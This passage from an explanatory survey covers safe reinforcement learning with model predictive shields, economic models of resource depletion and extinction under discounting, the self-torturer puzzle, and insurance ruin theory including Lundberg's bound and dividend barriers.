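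Robots usually have too many variables for a grid, so researchers combine short plans with approximate information about what comes later. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) use a simple backup policy, such as braking, and a learned continuation value in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

At each step, a neural network proposes an action. The program simulates the resulting state and checks whether the backup policy could bring the system safely to rest from there. If it could, the program takes the proposed action. If not, an older method, model predictive shielding, would hand control to the backup policy, which might stop the robot in front of an obstacle and leave it there. The new method instead searches for a plan of several steps that makes progress while staying in states from which the backup policy still works, and uses the backup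 policy only if this search fails.

The planner maximises the rewards within the plan plus the learned value of the final state. In the paper's illustration, two routes around an obstacle look equally good within the planning horizon, but one later runs through a puddle. The learned value lets the planner choose the other route.

The main experiments used five-step plans. In eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the new method had to override the neural network about 21 times per episode on average, compared with 90 for the older method. (These averages come from the paper's table of results. Its text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match the table.)

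Banerjee and colleagues then compared horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps on one of the hardest tasks, in which a robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. One-step plans did much worse than five-step plans, with lower rewards and more overrides. Nine-step plans learned faster than five-step plans, but both eventually reached the same performance.

The poor result for one-step plans is consistent with the claim that one step is enough with an exact continuation value, because the program had to learn its continuation value, which was often wrong early in training. All three versions used the same safety check, so the experiment shows how the horizon affected performance, not safety. The safety guarantee requires a perfect model of a deterministic system.

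The search needed to explore ten states at the end of the plan grew roughly exponentially as the horizon increased from 2 to 9 steps. The five-step planner took about 0.4 seconds per decision when it had to intervene, although the code was not optimised for speed.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (April 2026) tested the effect of the horizon on safety more directly in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*. In their simulation, a seven-jointed robot arm with weakened motors had to move a heavy load past an obstacle. They trained a neural network to approximate the Hamilton–Jacobi safety value and required every plan to end in a state that the network rated safe.

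They compared this method with a plain planner that avoided the obstacle only within its horizon, and with the same planner plus a safety filter based on the same network. They ran each method from 100 random positions at each horizon. The table shows the share of trials without a collision.

| Steps planned | Time covered | Plain planner | Plain planner with safety filter | Planner with terminal constraint |
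|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.24 s | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.32 s | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.40 s | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 | 0.48 s | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 | 0.60 s | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The terminal constraint helped most when plans were short. At six steps it raised the share of safe trials by 27 percentage points, but at fifteen steps the gain was 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 trials per method. Most of the plain planner's improvement came between six and ten steps, which suggests that planning about 0.4 seconds ahead was enough to predict most of the avoidable collisions in this task.

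In principle, the terminal constraint should have prevented every collision from a safe starting position, but it failed in 83 trials across the five horizons. In 72 of these, the arm was still in a state that the network rated as safe when the computer failed to find a plan that met the constraint. The main cause was therefore difficulty in solving the planning problem rather than too short a horizon. The network's safety values are also not guaranteed to be correct.

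The constraint was also slow to compute. In this simulation, planning fifteen steps ahead without it took less time than planning six steps ahead with it (23 milliseconds on average, compared with 34) and was at least as safe. Wang and colleagues expect that a better-optimised network would reduce the planning time.

The constraint did better on a real arm. With twelve-step plans covering 0.6 seconds, the constrained planner avoided colliding with a virtual obstacle in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3 for the plain planner and 4 for the safety filter. With only ten trials per method, a difference at least as large as that between the constrained and plain planners would occur about 7% of the time even if they were equally safe.

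## Why would a decision-maker who cares about the future still use up the reserve?

A decision-maker who counts every future reward may still use up the reserve, for three main reasons. Failing may be worth more to him than restraint once he has discounted the later rewards. He may plan to stop in time but change the plan when the time comes. Or each loss may seem too small to be a reason for stopping. (An agent can also fail because it has learned the wrong values, as a later section explains.)

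### When using up the reserve is the best choice

In the ten-unit example, the best policy depends on the discount factor. The table gives the total discounted reward from level 10 under three policies.

| Policy | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 40 | 6.7 |
| Draw to level 4, then hold | 45.3 | 9.6 |
| Always draw | 24.1 | 9.7 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the best policy uses up the buffer of 6 units and then holds at level 4. At γ = 0.7, the best policy, by a small margin, is to run the system to failure. The totals used to compare policies already include every future step, so a longer horizon would not change the choice.

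The last two policies differ only from level 4 onwards. Compared with holding there, drawing until failure gains 1 unit at each of the next four steps and then loses 2 units at every later step. After discounting, the gain is (1 − γ⁴)/(1 − γ) and the loss is 2γ⁴/(1 − γ). The gain is larger when

γ⁴ < 1/3

which means when γ is below about 0.76. (This is also Denis's threshold γ* for the example, because the best policy is the same for every γ above it.)

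When failure is further away, milder discounting is enough to make it the preferred outcome. With the same payoffs and a delay of thirty steps, the condition becomes γ³⁰ < 1/3, so any γ below about 0.964 leads to failure. If each step is a year, a 4% discount rate meets this condition.

A designer can change the choice by adding a penalty for failure. In this example, Thomas and colleagues' formula from the previous section gives a minimum penalty of 1/γ⁴ − 3 per step, which is zero at γ ≈ 0.76 and about 1.2 at γ = 0.7.

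Whether using up the reserve at γ = 0.7 is a mistake depends on why the decision-maker discounts the future. If γ represents a 30% risk per step that some unrelated event ends the system, the system has only a 24% chance of lasting another four steps, so saving the reserve would make little sense. Discounting is harder to defend if it only reflects impatience, especially when other people will bear the consequences of failure. The economist Nicholas Stern argues that discounting for pure impatience is unethical, as Strulik (2017) notes in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*.

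### Profitable extinction

The same reasoning can apply to a reserve that grows back. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, Clark (1973) argued that an owner with no competitors may maximise profit by hunting a slow-breeding species, such as the blue whale, to extinction. Whales left in the sea are an investment that grows as they breed. If the population grows by at most 3% a year and the bank pays 5%, the owner may earn more by killing all the whales and banking the proceeds.

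Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give a rule for the stock x that the owner of a fishery should keep:

F′(x) − c′(x) · F(x) / (p − c(x)) = δ

The owner should keep the fish stock x at the level where the yearly return on leaving one more fish in the sea equals the yearly discount rate δ: F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ. Here F(x) is the yearly natural growth of the stock, F′(x) is the amount that one more fish adds to that growth, p is the price of a fish, and c(x) is the cost of catching one. Fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them, so c′(x) is negative and the second term favours a larger stock.

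Suppose that catching fish costs nothing. Suppose also that the stock's growth rate falls in a straight line, from r when the stock is tiny to zero when it reaches the most the sea can support, K. The rule then gives

x = (K/2) · (1 − δ/r)

With r = 10% and δ = 5%, the owner keeps a quarter of K. With δ at 10% or more, he keeps nothing.

Catching fish costs money, however, and that cost can protect the last of them. Clark's result requires the price of a fish to exceed the cost of catching it even when hardly any are left, a condition that Sinn (1982) examines in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*. Suppose a day's fishing costs 50, a fish sells for 10, and the daily catch is the square root of the stock. At a stock of 25, the catch is 5 fish a day, which cost 10 each. Below 25, fishing loses money, so the owner leaves at least 25 fish in the sea however impatient he is. Sinn considers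 this kind of protection plausible for fish scattered over the ocean. It may fail for fish that swim in dense shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, because they can stay cheap to catch even when few are left.

Many species also have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births and the species cannot recover. If the minimum is 40 in the example above, fishing is still profitable when the population falls below it, so the rising cost of catching the last fish ends the fishing too late to save the species.

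Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proves that extinction can then be the most profitable choice at any positive discount rate, provided that it is still profitable to catch some fish below the minimum and the stock starts close enough to that minimum. This is because a stock just above the minimum grows extremely slowly. Suppose the excess over the minimum grows by at most 10% a year, compounded continuously. A stock 1 tonne above the minimum then needs at least 69 years to be 1,000 tonnes above it. At a discount rate of 5%, profits that far away are worth about 3% of their face value, so catching the remaining fish now can easily be more profitable.

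At a discount rate of 1%, the same profits keep half their value. Cropper's theorem still holds, so a low discount rate can't rule out extinction, but the stock might have to be much closer to the minimum before extinction pays.

A large stock can also protect a species from an impatient owner. Cropper considers a species without a minimum viable population, whose owner gains less from each extra fish as the catch grows. If the discount rate exceeds the species' highest growth rate, the owner does best by fishing a small initial stock to extinction, but a large one may still settle at a sustainable level.

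These results differ from the ten-unit example in what restraint costs. A decision-maker who holds at level 4 collects 2 units immediately. The owner of a nearly extinct stock must go almost without income for decades. (Companies can face a similar choice, since the dividend policy that pays shareholders most can make ruin certain, as the next section explains.)

### Plans that postpone restraint

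So far, the decision-maker has carried out his plan, but he may not if his preferences change as the future gets closer. People and other animals tend to discount the near future steeply and the distant future more gently, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward D days away has a weight of 1/(1 + D).

Someone with these weights chooses between 10 units on one day and 15 units on the next. Ten days in advance, the 10 units are worth 10/11, or about 0.9, and the 15 units are worth 15/12, or 1.25, so he plans to wait for the 15. When the first day arrives, the 10 units count in full and the 15 count for only 7.5, so he takes the 10. With a constant discount factor he would never change his mind, because the later reward would always have γ times the weight of the earlier one.

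The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a woman who wants to save for retirement. Each time she could pay into her savings, she prefers to buy one more treat first. She always intends to start saving soon, but may never start.

Hepburn's *Hyperbolic discounting and resource collapse* (2003) models a planner who discounts the future hyperbolically and manages a renewable resource over three periods. The planner is "naive", meaning he doesn't expect his preferences to change. If the stock is close to the minimum viable population and its regeneration rate lies within a certain range, the stock collapses without him foreseeing it.

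An invented fishery shows why both conditions matter. This year's catch can be large (30 tonnes) or moderate (19 tonnes). A large catch leaves the stock close to its minimum. Another 30 tonnes next year would destroy it, whereas a catch of 10 tonnes would let it recover and supply 36 tonnes in the third year. After a moderate catch, the fishery can supply 30 tonnes next year and 36 the year after. The planner gives full weight to the current year's catch, half to the next year's and a third to the one after that.

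| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the naive planner intends | 30 | 10 | 36 | 47 |
| What the naive planner does | 30 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| What a planner who expects to change his mind does | 19 | 30 | 36 | 46 |

The naive planner takes 30 tonnes this year and intends to take 10 next year. When next year comes, catching 10 tonnes and then 36 the year after is worth 10 + 36/2 = 28 to him, while catching 30 tonnes immediately is worth 30, so he takes the 30 and the stock collapses.

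He would keep to his plan if the recovered stock could supply more than 40 tonnes, and would plan the collapse from the beginning if it could supply less than 30. He causes a collapse he had not planned only between those two figures, which probably explains why Hepburn's result holds only for a range of regeneration rates. The stock must also be near its minimum, or a second large catch would not destroy it.

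Hepburn finds the same pattern in a model that runs forever, where the naive planner always plans to reduce consumption and never does. Replanning kept the five-step planner in the previous section from depleting the reserve, because its plans left depletion until the end and it always replanned before then. Replanning has the opposite effect on a naive hyperbolic planner, who postpones restraint in each plan and so never reaches it.

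*Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* (Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou, 2011) studies a planner whose discount rate falls over time. His best plan is to fish heavily at first, while the rate is high, and let the stock recover later. This can work if he sticks to the plan, but if he keeps recalculating, he always fishes heavily, and the stock can fall so far that extinction becomes the optimal policy. Committing to the latest plan then no longer helps, because that plan is to catch the remaining fish.

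Hepburn offers his model as an explanation for the collapse of Peruvian anchovy and Atlantic cod, and Duncan and colleagues relate theirs to the anchovy collapse of the 1970s. Changing preferences could explain these collapses, but the models don't show that they did. Boats competing for the same fish can deplete a stock even if nobody's preferences change, and Sinn singles out the anchovy as cheap to catch even when few remain.

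### Foresight and commitment

Economists call a planner "sophisticated" if he expects his own preferences to change. In the invented fishery, he foresees that he would take 30 tonnes next year whatever he now intends, so he takes only 19 tonnes this year, and the stock survives. By his own reckoning in year 1, he does better than the naive planner's 45 but worse than the full 47 he would get with a binding quota of 10 tonnes next year.

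Hepburn, Duncan and Papachristodoulou (2010), in *Behavioural economics, hyperbolic discounting and environmental policy*, also find that the danger comes from a planner's inability to commit. The retirement saver could join a scheme that takes money from her pay automatically, penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. The notice period forces her to decide while the treat is still some way off. A fishery could similarly set quotas several years in advance and make them hard to change.

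A decision-maker who plans ahead can still draw the reserve below the level where he planned to stop. Suppose that, in a variant of the ten-unit example, γ is 0.8 and he also multiplies every reward after the current step by 0.4. The weights are then 1, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, which approximates hyperbolic discounting. At level 10 he plans to stop at level 4, but when he gets there, drawing is worth about 5.3 and holding 5.2, so he draws.

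A sophisticated decision-maker at level 5 knows that this will happen. He draws as well, because drawing until failure is worth 5.8, while holding at level 5 forever is worth 5.2. He would stop at level 4 only if he had a binding commitment to do so.

Strulik sees two drawbacks in relying on sophisticated planners. They are in effect playing a game against their successors, and a different plan could sometimes make some of them better off and none worse off. Their strategies also look difficult to put into practice.

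His own solution keeps a falling discount rate but ties it to the calendar. The rate in year t is

ρ(t) = αβ / (1 + αt)

where α and β are constants that set how high the rate starts and how fast it falls. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, the rate is 20% in year 0, 10% in year 10 and 5% in year 30. Someone who makes a new plan in year 30 uses 5% for that year and doesn't go back to 20%. Planners at different dates therefore agree about how to compare any two future years, and nobody has a reason to abandon the earlier plan.

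Strulik compares this falling rate with the constant rate that gives the same total value to an endless steady income, which is 10% with the figures above. If a fish stock can grow by at most 6% a year, the constant rate leads the owner to run it down towards zero. The falling rate drops below 6% after about 23 years, and the best plan then moves the stock towards the level that gives the largest sustainable catch.

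Strulik concludes that extinction is impossible under this kind of discounting, but his model has no minimum viable population, so a stock can recover from any level above zero. If there is a minimum, the high early rates could push the stock below it before the rate falls. The discount rate also has to depend on the calendar date. Britain and France already use falling rates to evaluate public projects, but a schedule that restarted at its highest rate with each new evaluation would bring back the changes of plan.

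### Quinn's self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case in which someone whose preferences never change can still ruin himself one step at a time. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may try out all the settings, but he must then return to his current one and either stay there or move up by one. Each move up pays $10,000, and he can never move back down.

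He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly give back the $10 million to return to 0. Some ordinary temptations are similar. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes passing a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One doughnut makes practically no difference to his health, however many he has already eaten, but eating one every day would harm it.

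Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, finds five assumptions in Quinn's case:

1. What the man ought to do depends only on how well his options satisfy his actual preferences.
2. At every setting below 1,000, he is able to move up by one and stop there.
3. At every setting below 1,000, he would rather stop one setting higher than stop where he is.
4. He is always rational and fully informed, so every week he does what he ought to do.
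5. He would rather stay at 0 forever than end up at 1,000.

Assumptions 1 to 3 suggest that he ought to move up every week, because he would prefer the next setting and could stop there. By assumption 4, he will then go all the way to 1,000. But assumption 5 suggests that he ought not to make the first move if it leads to 1,000, so he both ought and ought not to leave 0.

The argument for moving up compares the best results he could achieve after each choice, an approach philosophers call possibilism. The argument against moving up compares what he would in fact do after each choice, which is called actualism. Portmore thinks both approaches are wrong.

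The man's preferences form a loop, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Many decision theorists regard such loops as irrational. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a dollar for each of three trades and end up with his original computer and three dollars less. Quinn replies, and Portmore agrees, that telling the man to get better preferences is no use if he can't change them, and he still has to decide what to do.

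### Is there a best place to stop?

Chappell's blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) argues that assumption 3 rests on a mistake about pain. If two settings felt identical whenever the man couldn't tell them apart, 0 would feel identical to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, so 1,000 would feel identical to 0. Some neighbouring settings must therefore differ in how much they hurt, even though he can't notice the difference. If pain and money can be weighed against each other, some setting offers the best balance, and he is wrong to prefer the next one.

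Some arithmetic supports this. If going back from 1,000 to 0 is worth more than $10 million to him, the 1,000 moves together cost him more than $10 million in pain. The average cost is more than $10,000 per move, so at least one move costs more than it pays. (This assumes that each move's pain has a value in money and that these values add up.)

One commenter on the post objects that the steps could be so small that even indirect comparisons would fail to separate neighbouring settings. That can't be true of every pair if each comparison has a definite result. The man can tell 1,000 from 0 but can't tell 1 from 0, so there must be a first setting on the dial that he can tell from 0. Comparing with 0 then separates that setting from the one just below it. The objection works only if the results of the comparisons are vague or vary between trials. (Quinn does describe the man's preferences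 as partly indeterminate.)

The same commenter's better objection is that the man may care only about pain he can notice. In that case his preferences do form a loop, and no setting is best by his own standards. Chappell replies that such preferences are unreasonable, because no consistent scale of value could match them. White holds that anyone who rejects assumption 3 is denying that there is a puzzle. He thinks that if a doctor offered the man a single choice between any two neighbouring settings, such as 799 and 800, it would be reasonable to choose the higher one and take the extra $10,000.

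The disagreement is therefore about whether a difference that someone can never notice directly can make his life worse. If it can, Chappell has solved the puzzle; otherwise, the man needs some other reason to stop.

### Keeping to a plan

Another reply is that he should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start, such as setting 300, and keep to it. Several philosophers have tried to explain why, on reaching 300, he shouldn't move to 301 even though he would prefer it. Michael Bratman argues that a rational planner considers how he will see the matter later. A man who revises his plan whenever he prefers the next setting will end up at 1,000 and regret it.

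David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that rationality means following the method of deciding that serves a person best overall, even when it requires a choice that he doesn't prefer at the time. In Gregory Kavka's "toxin puzzle", a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make him ill for a day. He receives the money before he is due to drink, and keeps it whether he drinks or not. Gauthier and McClennen therefore conclude that someone who did well to form the intention ought to drink the toxin, which many people find hard to believe.

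White's objection applies to all theories that rely on plans. A man who never made a plan and went all the way to 1,000 would have broken no intention, but he would still have acted irrationally. It isn't enough to say that he should have made a plan, because another man without a plan might happen to stop at 300 and avoid the main mistake. White concludes that making plans may be good advice, but that plans don't explain what is wrong with going to 1,000.

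### Judging the whole series of choices

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman locate the mistake in the series of choices as a whole. The man wants a life without too much pain, which is a vague goal. To achieve it, he must refuse the money at some point, but there is no particular week in which he must refuse. Each move up can be rational even though making all 1,000 is not. His goal permits him to turn down the option that looks best in a given week, and he must do so often enough to achieve that goal.

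A decision-maker who cares about the future but uses up the reserve is like someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing prevents him from finishing the memo, but he must stop at some point to finish it. He doesn't need to have chosen that point in advance.

White agrees that the error lies in the series but finds the account incomplete because it doesn't explain when the permission applies. He imagines a writer whose office is near a leaking nuclear plant. Writing there serves the writer's goal of finishing an article, and no particular hour of writing is necessary. But he could write just as well at home, and staying will probably shorten his life considerably, so having a vague goal clearly doesn't permit him to stay. A principle that rules out staying might also require the self-torturer to take the money every week, unless the two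 cases differ in some further way.

White therefore proposes that the man may move up only if the move could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he made a plan. To work out which plans are reasonable, White borrows Erik Carlson's rule that the man should stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one.

If the decision-maker can't compare all the settings, he looks at a series with wider gaps, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. He should use the smallest gaps that still give a definite answer. If he prefers 300 to every lower setting in the series, but 350 is clearly worse than some earlier setting, he stops at 300.

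Under this rule, he can't compare each setting only with the one just below it. He could choose 800 if his only options were 799 and 800, but because he could have stopped at 300, he has to compare 800 with 300 as well.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrisoula Andreou argues that people judge outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, as well as preferring some to others. Even if the man always prefers the next setting to his current one, some settings can be acceptable and others not, and he should stop while he is still at an acceptable one. But the boundary may be vague, and a man near it could then tell himself that one more move won't make the difference.

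Portmore accepts that moving up always satisfies the man's preferences best, but denies that the man always ought to do it. He argues that in some circumstances the man could move up only by responding inappropriately to his reasons, and nobody can be required to do that. The man should therefore compare only the results he could achieve while responding appropriately. Whether he ought to move up then depends on which moves count as inappropriate responses, and deciding that takes a further account of what his reasons require.

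### Reserves with a measurable threshold

In the ten-unit example, the decision-maker knows the point of no return is at level 3. If γ is constant and above 0.76, he prefers drawing to holding from level 10 down to level 5, but not at level 4. Assumption 3 is false at that one level, so his preferences don't form a loop. Chappell's reply therefore applies in full: there is a best place to stop, and anyone who thinks the next unit can't matter is wrong about the unit at level 4.

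Carlson's rule gives the same answer, because drawing six times is better than drawing fewer times and better than drawing a seventh time, which leads to failure. But the decision-maker doesn't need the rule, because he would already stop at level 4 if he correctly compared drawing with holding. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account doesn't fit the example, because it concerns goals for which no single act is necessary, and here holding at level 4 is necessary. Andreou's and Portmore's proposals are also unnecessary, because the decision-maker already prefers not to cross the threshold.

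Resoluteness still helps when discounting is hyperbolic. The decision-maker with weights of 1, 0.32 and 0.256 knows exactly where the threshold is and crosses it anyway. If he could keep to the plan he made at level 10, he would stop at level 4 without anyone having to bind him. None of these replies gives a decision-maker with a constant γ of 0.7 a reason to stop, because his preferences are consistent and he carries out his plan.

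Many reserves have a threshold that nobody has located exactly. A bricklayer can add up the hours he spends kneeling, but he can't feel what one hour does to his cartilage. Chappell's reply still helps here because he treats the problem as a decision under uncertainty, in which a small loss matters if it might be the one that crosses the threshold.

Suppose γ is 0.95 and the decision-maker doesn't know where the point of no return is. Compared with holding, a draw gains 1 unit if it doesn't cross that point and loses about 29 if it does, assuming failure follows as quickly as in the original example. One more draw is worthwhile only if the chance of crossing is below about 3%. If the point of no return were equally likely to be at any of ten levels, the first draw would have a 10% chance of crossing it, and the best policy would be never to draw.

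## How large should the reserve be, and how should behaviour change as it runs low?

A larger starting reserve can usually make failure as unlikely as the decision-maker wants if the reserve grows on average, but no starting amount prevents failure if it shrinks on average. Whether the reserve grows or shrinks on average also largely determines whether someone with a low reserve should be careful or gamble.

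### A reserve that rises and falls by chance

Suppose a reserve rises by 1 with probability p at each step and otherwise falls by 1, and the system fails when the reserve reaches 0. The ruin probability is the chance that the system ever fails.

To find it, let q be the chance that a reserve of 1 ever reaches 0. With probability 1 − p it does so on the next step. With probability p it rises to 2 and then has to lose two units. The chance of ever losing one unit is q at every level, because the odds never change, so the chance of losing two is q². Therefore

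q = (1 − p) + p · q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = (1 − p)/p. If p is above one half, the reserve tends to grow and has some chance of never reaching 0, which rules out q = 1. A reserve of u has to lose u units in turn, so its ruin probability is

ψ(u) = ((1 − p)/p)^u

At p = 0.55, the ruin probability is about 13% for a reserve of 10, 1.8% for 20 and 0.24% for 30. Each extra unit lowers it by about 18%. Reducing it to 1% takes 23 units at p = 0.55 but 116 units at p = 0.51, so a small error in estimating p can leave the reserve far too small.

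If p is one half or less, (1 − p)/p is at least 1, and ruin is certain from every starting level. A larger reserve then only delays ruin. At p = 0.45, a reserve of 10 lasts 100 steps on average, and a reserve of 1,000 lasts 10,000.

If the system has a point of no return above 0, u should be the distance to that point. With a point of no return at level 3, as in the ten-unit example, a reserve of 10 is only 7 units from certain failure. At p = 0.55, this makes the ruin probability 25% instead of 13%.

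### The insurance model and Lundberg's bound

Insurers face the same problem with losses of varying size. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced in 1903, an insurer's reserve at time t is

U(t) = u + c · t − (the total of all claims up to time t)

The insurer starts with capital u and collects premiums at a constant rate c. Claims arrive at random at an average rate λ, and their sizes are independent with mean m. To survive, the insurer must charge more than the average cost of claims, so c = (1 + θ) · λ · m, where θ > 0 is the "loading". *Computation of ruin probabilities for general discrete-time Markov models* (2013) notes that if average claims exceed average premiums, ruin has probability 1 for every initial capital.

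Yuyu Chen (2026), in the lecture notes *M8 Ruin Models*, gives an exact formula for claims with an exponential distribution, in which large claims become rare quickly. With a mean claim of 1 and a loading of 25%, the formula becomes

ψ(u) = 0.8 · e^(−0.2u)

This gives about 11% for a reserve of 10, 1.5% for 20 and 0.2% for 30, close to the figures for the simple reserve at p = 0.55.

For other kinds of claim there is often no simple formula, but Lundberg found an upper bound:

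ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru)

Here R, the "adjustment coefficient", is the positive number that solves

E[e^(RX)] = 1 + (1 + θ) · m · R

where X is the size of a claim and E means the average. This choice of R keeps the average of e^(−R × reserve) constant over time. That quantity starts at e^(−Ru), and at ruin it is at least 1, because the reserve is then zero or negative. If ruin had a probability above e^(−Ru), the average would have to rise above its starting value, which it can't do.

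The bound also gives a rule for sizing the reserve. To keep the ruin probability at or below ε, the insurer needs at most

u = ln(1/ε) / R

With R = 0.2 and ε = 1%, this reserve is 23 times the mean claim. Raising the loading from 25% to 50% reduces it to 14. If the loading stays at 25% but every claim costs exactly 1, a reserve of 11 is enough, so variation in claim size accounts for about half of the 23.

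The arrival rate λ doesn't appear in the equation for R. An insurer with twice as many claims and twice the premium income has the same ruin probability, but if ruin happens, it happens sooner.

*M8 Ruin Models* notes that no insurer lasts forever, and that regulators may instead require a high probability, such as 99%, of staying solvent over a set period. The chance of ruin within a period is never higher than the chance of eventual ruin, so a reserve sized by Lundberg's rule is more than large enough to meet such a requirement. The model leaves out expenses, interest and reinsurance.

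### Losses that are occasionally enormous

Lundberg's bound requires very large claims to be extremely rare. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* states that the average of e^(RX) must be finite for some positive R. For a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, this average is infinite for every positive R, so the equation for R has no solution.

The ruin probability still falls as the reserve grows, but much more slowly. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) contrasts the two cases, and *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) restates the standard approximation for heavy tails and large reserves:

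ψ(u) ≈ (1/θ) · (1/m) · ∫ P(X > y) dy, with the integral running from u to infinity

Suppose claims are Pareto distributed and exceed x with probability (1 + x/2)^(−3). The mean is still 1, and with a loading of 25% the approximation becomes 4/(1 + u/2)². At a reserve of 100, this gives a ruin probability of about 0.15%, compared with less than 2 in a billion for exponential claims. Cutting the risk by a further factor of ten requires 11.5 more units of reserve if claims are exponential, but about three times the reserve if they are Pareto.

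Heavy tails also change how ruin happens. Two claims add up to a huge total mainly when one of them is huge by itself, so a large reserve that fails usually fails because of one claim. The proof in *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* relies on the related fact that, as the starting reserve grows, the debt left at ruin becomes almost certain to exceed any fixed amount. Watching for a low reserve gives little protection here, because the reserve may look ample until a single claim wipes it out.

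### Losses with a shared cause

The bound also assumes that losses are independent. *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks* (Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel, 2011) studies claims that all depend on a quantity nobody knows in advance, such as the average cost of a new kind of injury. The claims are independent only once that quantity is fixed.

For example, suppose claim sizes are exponentially distributed and, per unit of time, one claim arrives on average and the premium is 1.25. The mean claim is 0.9 with probability 90% and 1.9 with probability 10%. Its overall average is still 1, so the loading looks like 25%.

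| Starting reserve | Ruin probability, mean claim known to be 1 | Ruin probability, mean claim 0.9 or 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.8% | 12.9% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The ruin probability never drops below 10%, however large the reserve, because in one case out of ten the premium doesn't cover the claims and ruin is certain. Albrecher and colleagues show that, in general, as the reserve grows, the ruin probability approaches the chance that the premium is too low to cover the claims.

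They also give an example that produces Pareto claims. With the same individual claim sizes and loading as in the Pareto example above, the ruin probability is about 26% at a reserve of 10 and 22.2% at 100, and it never drops below 21.7%. Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel (2013), in *On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities*, find that the ruin probability behaves like A + B/u for a wide class of such models. A larger reserve can reduce only the B/u part. Where A is above zero, lowering it requires a higher premium or another way of reducing the average loss.

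Correlation keeps the ruin probability above a floor only when the reserve may turn out to be shrinking on average. Albrecher and colleagues show that if the premium covers even the worst possible mean claim, the ruin probability still falls exponentially as the starting reserve grows.

Correlation that fades over time means the reserve must be larger, but it does not create a floor on the risk of ruin. Suppose the simple reserve at p = 0.55 moves in runs of five identical steps, so it gains or loses 5 at a time. A starting reserve of 10 then has a 67% chance of ruin, and bringing this back to 13% takes a reserve of 50. *Ruin problems for risk processes with dependent phase-type claims* (2020) similarly finds that when a severe claim can make further severe claims more likely, the modelled risk of ruin stays substantial at much larger reserves than it would if the claims were independent.

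Pollution can produce this kind of correlation. Minier, Loisel and Mamode Khan (2026), in *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue*, model an insurer that covers damage from PFAS, industrial chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. Each new case leads to a further claim for clean-up and health care, which recurs from one period to the next with probability ρ. Each case therefore leads to 1/(1 − ρ) such claims on average, or 2 at ρ = 0.5 and 10 at ρ = 0.9.

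Minier and colleagues expect ρ to be at least 0.5 for PFAS, though they rely on intuition because data are lacking. They find that an insurer who ignores the dependence underestimates the risk. But when individual claims are light-tailed, the model still has an adjustment coefficient, so a larger reserve remains effective.

### Paying out the surplus

So far the insurer has kept everything it earned, but shareholders want dividends, and every dividend reduces the reserve. In 1957 Bruno de Finetti asked how a company should pay dividends to maximise their expected discounted total before ruin. He used a reserve that moves up or down by 1, like the one at the start of this section. *Convexity of ruin probability and optimal dividend strategies* (2011) recounts that he showed the best policy is a payout barrier, where the company pays nothing while the reserve is at or below a level b and pays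 out everything above b.

The reserve can then never rise above b, so b losses in a row are always enough to empty it. Such a run has a positive probability however large b is, so over unlimited time it is certain to happen. The company is therefore eventually ruined, even though it makes money on average.

The table gives the best barrier for a reserve with p = 0.55. The last two columns assume the company starts at the barrier.

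| Discount factor γ | Best barrier | Average steps until ruin | Ruin probability with no payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7 | about 99 | 25% |
| 0.999 | 28 | about 14,800 | 0.4% |

Keeping one more unit in reserve postpones ruin but also postpones a dividend. When the reserve is already large, the extra protection is worth less than paying the dividend now. A more patient company sets a higher barrier and lasts much longer, but the best barrier is finite for every γ below 1. In the ten-unit example, the best policy for a patient decision-maker is to draw down to level 4 and then hold. This is also a kind of payout barrier, but it prevents failure because the reserve in that example cannot fall below 4 by chance.

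*On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) notes that the barrier strategy is optimal when insurance claims are exponentially distributed but not in general, and gives conditions under which it is optimal.

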